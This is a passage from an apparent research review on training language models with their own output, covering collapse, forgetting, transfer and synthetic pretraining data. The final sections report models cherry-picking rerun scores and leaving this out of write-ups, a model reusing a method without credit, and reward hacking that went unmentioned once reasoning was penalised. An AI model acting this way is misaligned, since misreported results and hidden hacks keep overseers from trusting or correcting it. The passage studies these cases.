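Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these numbers are hard to interpret without a suitable comparison. Responses to unrelated requests have a similarity of only about 0.11, but any two sensible responses to the same request will share a topic and much of their vocabulary. When they compared responses that expressed different ideas about the same request, the typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61.2% of pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method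 designed to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for responses with different ideas, so an effect remains, but it is far smaller than it appeared in the comparison with unrelated requests.

The best-known example in the original study is the request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues described two main groups of responses, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues analysed responses from 43 of the original models and found the river in 90.2% of the responses and weaving in only 3.3%, along with many rare images. The river did dominate, but the second group was mostly an artefact of reducing the data to two dimensions.

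No one knows whether people would do better. The river is among the oldest human metaphors for time, so the models may be reproducing human habits. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human responses for comparison but abandoned the pilot because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

They also tested whether changing the request increased diversity. Asking a model to write as a poet known for startling imagery increased the spread of its responses by 66% on one measure. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, a difference that could be due to chance, so the extra variety may have been largely in wording.

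None of this shows that self-training caused the sameness. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared training data or contamination with synthetic text as possible causes, but they couldn't check because developers keep the details of their training private.

### Whether training on mathematics helps with other tasks

Absolute Zero improved at mathematics after practising only on code, which is a hopeful sign for transfer. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether gains in mathematics carry over to a wider range of tasks. They compared more than 20 published reasoning models and found that many had improved in mathematics but not elsewhere. Models trained with reinforcement learning usually transferred their gains better than models fine-tuned on written solutions.

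Those models differed in many other ways, so the researchers ran a controlled experiment on a base model, Qwen3-14B. They trained one copy with GRPO on mathematics problems, rewarding correct final answers. They fine-tuned another copy on correct solutions that a larger Qwen model generated for the same problems. Each figure below is an average over four benchmarks.

| Type of task | Base model | Fine-tuned on solutions | Reinforcement learning |
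|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks with little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints an average of 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores behind it average 51.0.)

Both methods taught the model mathematics, but only fine-tuning made it worse at the simpler tasks. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, the model's score fell from 69.2 to 42.3 after fine-tuning but was 70.0 after reinforcement learning. Its programming score fell from 29.7 to 21.9 after fine-tuning and rose to 40.6 after reinforcement learning.

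The averages overstate the gains in other reasoning because most of the improvement comes from one planning benchmark, ACPBench, on which the base model scored 10.7 and both trained models scored above 65. The models probably improved that much after training on mathematics because they learned to give answers in a usable form. Without that benchmark, the base model averages 36.6, the fine-tuned model 37.5 and the reinforcement learning model 46.2, so reinforcement learning still shows a good deal of transfer but fine-tuning shows almost none. Formatting may also explain part of the damage from fine-tuning, since the fine-tuned model scored only 2.3 on a test of recognising false statements.

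The experiment changed both the training algorithm and the source of the data. The fine-tuned model learned from another model's solutions, while the reinforcement learning model learned from its own. The difference could therefore come from either change, and studies of forgetting have since separated their effects.

### Forgetting when a model edits itself

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a loop in which a model writes its own training data to learn new facts. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", usually a list of statements that follow from the passage. It trains on the passage and the self-edit, then answers questions without seeing either. An outer loop uses ReST-EM, the method from Singh and colleagues, to train the model to write self-edits like those that led to the best answers.

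Training on the passage alone gave 33.5% accuracy, barely above the original model's 32.7%. Adding self-edits raised accuracy to 39.7% before the outer loop trained the model to write them, and to 47.0% after two rounds of that training. Edits written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model, gave 46.3%. All the facts came from human-written passages, so the model was learning how to study new material but didn't discover anything beyond it.

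Zweiger and colleagues then had the model learn one passage after another and retested it on all the earlier ones. Accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined as the edits accumulated but didn't collapse completely. SEAL had no protection against forgetting, so the result is a baseline for later methods to improve on. *STABLE* (2025) adds a gate that tests each self-edit for forgetting before accepting it, though such a gate can protect only the knowledge and skills it tests.

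### Why training on fresh samples preserves old skills

Many self-training loops cause much less forgetting than SEAL. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools. They used dozens of settings to compare methods at the same level of new skill. Reinforcement learning left scores on unrelated benchmarks nearly unchanged, while fine-tuning improved the new skill but weakened old ones.

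They explain this by how far training moves the model. The KL divergence from the original model π₀ to the trained model π is

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y) log(π₀(y) / π(y))

summed over possible outputs y. It grows as the trained model stops producing what the original would have produced. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the divergence on the *new* task predicted how much the model forgot about *old* ones. In a small image-recognition experiment, it accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, and for 71% in the language models.

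Reinforcement learning tends to keep the divergence small because it reweights answers that the model already gives. A short calculation shows why. Let p be the model's distribution of answers, s the share of them that are correct, and p\* the distribution left after discarding the wrong ones. For any distribution q that contains only correct answers,

KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q ‖ p\*) + log(1/s)

The last term is fixed, and the other is zero only when q equals p\*. By this measure, filtering a model's own answers is therefore the smallest change that gives perfect accuracy.

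For example, suppose a model gives one right answer 60% of the time, another right answer 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Filtering out the wrong answer leaves the two right answers at 75% and 25%, a divergence of 0.32 bits from the original model. Fine-tuning on a teacher that always writes the second right answer gives a divergence of 2.32 bits. Both make the model perfectly accurate, but the second removes the answer it used to give most often. The argument isn't quite complete, because this calculation measures the divergence in the opposite direction from the one that best predicted forgetting. In the image experiment, though, both directions predicted forgetting well.

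Two further tests support the explanation. In the image experiment, the researchers worked out which set of correct labels required the smallest move, and fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In the science task, a simple algorithm that learned only from the model's own correct answers behaved much like GRPO, which also learns from incorrect ones. The important factor was the source of the data. Researchers call data "on-policy" when it comes from the model in its current state.

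Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each model trained on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, and the researchers then tested it on the other tasks, along with mathematics and safety. These are the changes in percentage points for the two largest models, where fine-tuning used correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model:

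| Model and task | Fine-tuning: trained task | Fine-tuning: other tasks | GRPO: trained task | GRPO: other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, IFEval | +25.2 | −27.8 | +18.4 | −3.4 |
| Llama, MMLU | +11.1 | −38.5 | +14.6 | +0.2 |
| Llama, Countdown | +25.5 | −36.4 | +60.4 | +0.5 |
| Qwen, IFEval | +24.2 | −5.6 | +17.0 | −0.2 |
| Qwen, MMLU | +9.4 | −14.6 | +8.4 | −0.2 |
| Qwen, Countdown | +10.4 | −29.2 | +29.2 | +0.3 |

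The most useful result for self-training is that a model forgets less when its training data is fresh. A model trained on its own correct answers, all generated before training began, forgot a great deal. When it generated a new set at the start of each pass through the data, it forgot little or nothing and matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning. A likely reason is that repeated training on a fixed set pulls the model towards those particular answers, whereas new samples keep reflecting the other answers it would give.

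Chen and colleagues disagree with Shenfeld and colleagues on one point, finding that divergence from the original model didn't always predict forgetting. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also treats divergence as an incomplete explanation, and looks inside a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model instead. Reinforcement learning preserved more of the internal components that the model's earlier skills relied on, but the model learned the new task more slowly. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026), which reviews this debate, notes that such comparisons depend on both the training objective and the target answers.

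Methods other than reinforcement learning can also have this advantage. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), one model was both teacher and student, but only the teacher saw feedback. Training on the student's own attempts gave a better balance of learning and forgetting than GRPO. Fine-tuning on the same teacher's successful answers caused more forgetting.

### Replay and penalties

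When a developer has to use data from elsewhere, the oldest remedy is replay, which mixes earlier training data into the new data. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) combined replay of text similar to the original pretraining data with a penalty for diverging from the original model. With a weak penalty, the model learned as much as in ordinary fine-tuning and forgot less than a seventh as much. A penalty ten times stronger removed nearly all the forgetting, but the model learned slightly less. Replay also takes more computing, since the best results used three times as much replayed text as new data.

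Penalties for drifting from an earlier model seem to matter less in reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues ran GRPO with and without one and found a similar balance of gains and losses in most cases, except for Llama models trained on IFEval. Lin's programming loop also collapsed despite a constant penalty, so staying close to an earlier model doesn't prevent every kind of decline.

The replayed material can come from the model too. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained models on a series of tasks while replaying their own answers to earlier ones. Without replay, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model lost an average of 13.93 points on earlier tasks. Replaying its own answers to 10% of the earlier material cut the loss to 0.65 points, and 1% cut it to 2.29. Replaying the same small amount of original data also prevented most of the loss, leaving roughly 4.2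 points. But replaying the model's low-scoring answers did worse than replaying the original data.

Human data therefore has a smaller role here than in repeated training on unchecked output, where it prevents rare content from disappearing. A model can rehearse what it still knows by answering old prompts, but only if someone kept the prompts, and it can't rehearse a skill it has already lost.

### Skills that the scores leave out

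An average score can rise while one skill gets worse. If 19 skills improve by 2 points each and a twentieth falls by 30, the average rises by 0.4 points. Luo and colleagues found this in a Llama model trained on synthetic problems. To detect it, they had to tag each mathematics problem with the skills it required, then use a statistical model from educational testing to infer which skills the Llama model had mastered from its pattern of right and wrong answers.

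Summary measures of generality can mislead too. Wu and colleagues measured the gap between easy and hard algebra problems as

(accuracy on the easiest level − accuracy on the hardest) / accuracy on the easiest

The gap widened with all three of their training methods, including the one that raised overall accuracy on these problems. They took this to mean that the model had become better at easy problems at the expense of hard ones. But the gap would also widen if accuracy improved on both, for example from 50% to 60% on easy problems and from 10% to 11% on hard ones.

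Huan and colleagues' transfer index has a similar weakness, because it divides a model's relative gain on other tasks by its relative gain in mathematics. A second fine-tuned model, trained on shorter solutions, barely improved at mathematics and got worse at programming, yet it scored 741.5 for transfer to other reasoning, compared with 79.6 for the reinforcement learning model. Nearly all of that score came from dividing the jump on the planning benchmark by the small gain in mathematics.

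Retention studies cannot detect damage to skills they do not test, whatever formula they use. They use between four and a dozen benchmarks, most of which have short answers that a program can score. Few cover long conversations, rare languages or judgement in unfamiliar situations. Measuring divergence from the original model partly avoids this problem because it requires no list of old skills. However, Shenfeld and colleagues established its link to forgetting using six benchmarks and a 3-billion-parameter model, and they say its behaviour in frontier models is unknown.

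## What large deployed models show

The models that researchers retrain dozens of times to study forgetting are far smaller than the ones people use. Training a leading commercial model combines text rewritten by other models, reinforcement learning on the model's own answers, and a great deal of human work. Developers disclose only parts of this process, and nobody outside can repeat it with one part removed. Deployed models can therefore show whether generated data at this scale is compatible with rapid progress, but rarely how much of the progress it caused.

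### Rewritten web pages in pretraining

The usual way to make synthetic data for pretraining is to have a small language model rewrite web pages that people wrote, perhaps as questions and answers or in the tone of a textbook. *BeyondWeb* (2025), by the data company DatologyAI, calls this the dominant approach and lists Kimi K2, Qwen-2.5, Grok and GPT-5 among the models whose developers have reported using it heavily or gaining from it. In an older method, a large model writes documents from scratch. Cosmopedia, an open dataset made this way, has more than 39 million textbooks, blog posts and stories.

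DatologyAI compared several datasets by training models on mixtures of 60% ordinary web text and 40% synthetic text, then scoring each model by its average accuracy over 14 benchmarks. The smaller model trained on a trillion tokens and the larger on 180 billion.

| Training data | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| RedPajama (web text only) | 50.7 | 53.5 |
| Cosmopedia (written from scratch) | 52.2 | 55.8 |
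| WRAP (pages rewritten as questions and answers) | 52.5 | 55.3 |
| Nemotron-Synth (selected pages, rewritten in several ways) | 54.3 | 58.8 |
| BeyondWeb (selected pages, rewritten in several ways) | 57.4 | 60.8 |

A model with 8 billion parameters scored 63.7 when trained with BeyondWeb and 56.6 when trained on web text alone. With BeyondWeb, it needed 23.2 billion tokens to match the score the web-only model reached after 180 billion.

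DatologyAI sells data curation, and some of these comparisons favor its product. BeyondWeb starts from pages already selected for quality, while RedPajama is barely filtered, so the seven-point lead over RedPajama combines the effects of choosing better pages and rewriting them. Nemotron-Synth also starts from selected pages, and BeyondWeb leads it by only two to three points. Cosmopedia was at a disadvantage because it contains about 27 billion tokens, so the smaller model must have gone through it roughly 15 times to fill its 400-billion-token share.

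Most of the benefit of rewriting seems to come from putting what people wrote into a form that a model learns from more easily, rather than from passing on a stronger model's knowledge. If that knowledge were the main source, a bigger rewriter should produce much better data, but one with 8 billion parameters was only marginally better than one with 3 billion. A rewriter's general quality also did not predict the quality of its data, and simply asking a model to summarise web pages produced training data as good as Cosmopedia. Finzi and colleagues saw a similar effect of form when they reordered chess records.

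The 1-billion-parameter model improved on all 14 benchmarks, which is an encouraging sign that it stayed general. The gains ranged from 2.1 points on a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns to 14.8 points on school science questions. Text rewritten as lessons and quizzes probably suits school science especially well.

Some kinds of generated text helped much more than others. When human data was scarce, training on a model's continuations of web pages was little better than training on the same pages again. Text designed to fill gaps in web data did much better. One such gap is conversation, which makes up only 2.7% of web data although chat is a major use of these models. Adding more conversational text helped, but the benefit soon levelled off.

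None of this is a full self-training loop, because the model that rewrites the pages isn't the one being trained, there is only one round, and every document starts from a page that a person wrote. The results show that a training set can be 40% synthetic and produce a better model, at least up to 8 billion parameters. They don't show that a model can learn facts missing from the original pages.

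### What people still supply

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-documented large example of reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts. Developers of the leading closed models have published much less about the problems, rewards and settings they use in training.

Chen and colleagues classify improvement loops by who validates the result. In some, a person reviews every change. In others, an automatic signal drives the training, while people audit the outcome and decide whether to deploy the model. A fully closed loop has no human review. Nearly all the work in their survey belongs to the second group. They consider improvement against a fixed outside evaluator to be established industrial practice, but they do not consider loops that also rewrite their own standard of success to be established.

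People also do much of the work before such training begins. They have to write or collect the problems and, for software agents, build simulated applications like those in AppWorld. This work is expensive, but a model can then practise in the same environment millions of times.

For tasks without a single right answer, developers can pay experts to write rubrics, lists of what a good answer should contain. A legal rubric might require the answer to name the relevant statute, point out an expired deadline and avoid promising an outcome. Another model then grades thousands of answers against the rubric. Because an expert wrote the rubric, the reward doesn't depend only on a model's judgement. But rubrics also have the limits that Silver and Sutton see in human judges, since a good idea that isn't on the list earns no extra reward.

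### The web as a natural experiment

Since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, people have published large amounts of AI-written text, and developers' web crawlers collect some of it. If the results of the early collapse experiments held for the real web, models trained on later crawls should be getting worse.

The AI-written share of new text is hard to measure because automatic detectors can miss edited AI text and can mistake plain human prose for a model's. Even an accurate figure for new pages would overstate the share in a training set, because developers still have the old pages. Suppose an archive holds 100 units of text from before chatbots and grows by 10 units a year, half of it AI-written. After four years, 20 of its 140 units, or 14%, are AI-written. If nine-tenths of the new text were AI-written, the share would be 26%.

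Unlike in the experiments, people often filter and correct model output on the web before anyone trains on it. They also give models new information to write about. For example, OpenAI released mathematical results on October 6. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and revised 14 others. A crawler would have collected the mistakes on the first day but could have collected the corrections later. Most web text gets far less scrutiny, but some human selection is still better for training than none.

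Models have not visibly collapsed. Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's single scale combining many benchmarks (*The Epoch Brief*, November 2026). The previous record was 169, and the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's model roughly tied the new record. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, models reached 94% by September 2026. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd recalls predicting 32% for the end of the year, which was more optimistic than most forecasts.

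This rules out the most alarming version of model collapse, in which AI text on the web would already have made new models worse overall. It doesn't show that the text is harmless, because developers filter their crawls and other improvements could hide a modest loss. Collapse first removes rare content, such as obscure facts and unusual styles, and that loss would barely affect scores on a mathematics benchmark. A cleaner test would be to train identical models on equal amounts of text from different years, filtered the same way, and compare them on rare material as well as standard benchmarks.

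### Why a rising score doesn't identify its cause

The progress is just as hard to attribute to self-generated data, because computing power, human-made training material and algorithms have all grown or improved at the same time. If four inputs double every year, crediting one of them with all the progress fits the record as well as crediting all four equally.

Developers' own accounts provide limited evidence. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that Google credited Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more computing and organisational investment. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI researchers interviewed by the company credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. These are insiders' judgements rather than measurements, and neither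 company says how much worse its model would have been without model-generated training data.

Codex's contribution complicates this further, because an AI system that helps design a better training method can raise the next model's score even if that model trains on none of the system's output. The evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. But the estimate did not come from a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research, although some parts of the work were becoming automated. If both assessments are right, the effect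 of AI assistance differs a lot between companies.

Benchmarks often contain only tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train towards them, as Hong, Burnham and Bye point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026). Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards also works best on easily graded tasks. A benchmark average can therefore rise quickly because it covers the skills that these loops train, while providing little evidence about other skills. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that even within AI research, where the tests are unusually detailed, capabilities are getting harder to measure as they improve.

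### How general the best models are

Hong and colleagues tried to avoid this bias by giving models the work that Epoch's own staff do, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, and the researchers judged their work as they would a colleague's. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 65% on the grading rubric. The tasks were demanding, but that score is still far below 94%. In a November test of six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, Hong found that none met the standard expected of an employee.

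Models also perform unevenly on easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. In one, the model must look at a group of coffee mugs and count those at the front with no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four close variants, so a model that gets one right by chance may still fail the next.

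The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Given four chances, they solved every family. But when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and variants, they averaged only 85.8%. The models had the ability but did not use it reliably. This hardly matters for a single question, but it matters more in long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will complete 20 steps without a mistake only 54% of the time.

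Reinforcement learning should be good at fixing this kind of inconsistency, since it is best at raising pass@1 towards pass@k. The errors suggest one reason some of it remains. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text and symbols. A model that misreads a picture can reason carefully and still get the answer wrong. Training that mostly rewards better reasoning may therefore improve perception less, but this is a guess, because Kelly and colleagues did not vary the training.

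The exam also exaggerates how often models fail at simple questions, because the researchers kept a starting question only if at least one model from an earlier panel got it wrong at least once in four tries. Models would make fewer errors on an ordinary set of easy questions. But some of the models tested were newer than that panel, and this selection can't explain why they were still inconsistent.

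Success varies widely within technical work too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks without human help. Between August and mid-October, the rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs a model and serves its answers to users, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports. Serving code can be run, tested and timed, so the low figure suggests that models aren't necessarily good at every task a computer can check, though these tasks may simply have been harder. In October, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and OpenAI cautions that a change in those choices could explain part of the improvement.

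### Inventing a way to train on one's own output

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a new training technique. Epoch compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique humans recently invented in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, and had to propose ideas, write the code and run the experiments itself.

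GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. At equal running time, it achieved 15%. Even that small gain seems to have come from copying existing techniques. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both reported better results than their methods justified. They reran almost identical experiments and kept the best scores, which makes even a useless method look good. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol left its reruns out of its write-up.

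Two newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, but they still failed to match its results. GPT-6 Astra did best, partly reconstructing the method without acknowledging it. The models therefore have difficulty carrying out an idea as well as having one. The test covered only one technique, and Owen and Bye stress that models are improving very quickly. But the result is a reason for caution in generalizing from the proofs of 2026. Systems that can settle famous open problems in mathematics, where Lean can verify the answer, did poorly at a research task where the evidence is noisy and a good score may be luck.

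### Reward gaming in production training

Trying to get a high score by luck is close to reward hacking, which production models also attempt. Google reports that Gemini 4 Argon tried to game its grading in rare cases during training (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Even rare attempts matter, because training makes the ones that earn a reward more common, as happened in Egashira and colleagues' experiments.

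The same post describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's safety report. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer exposed to the training process, the model kept mentioning its hacks at about the same rate, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

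If those features track the number of hacks, silent hacks roughly quadrupled, from 11 to about 46 (126 × 36.4%) for every 100 hacks at the start. Google gives the episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. It also matters for developers who filter a model's solutions before training on them again, because a filter that caught every hack admitted in the reasoning would have removed 89% of hacks at the start of that run and 64% by the end. The remaining 36% would have gone into the next round's training data as good solutions.
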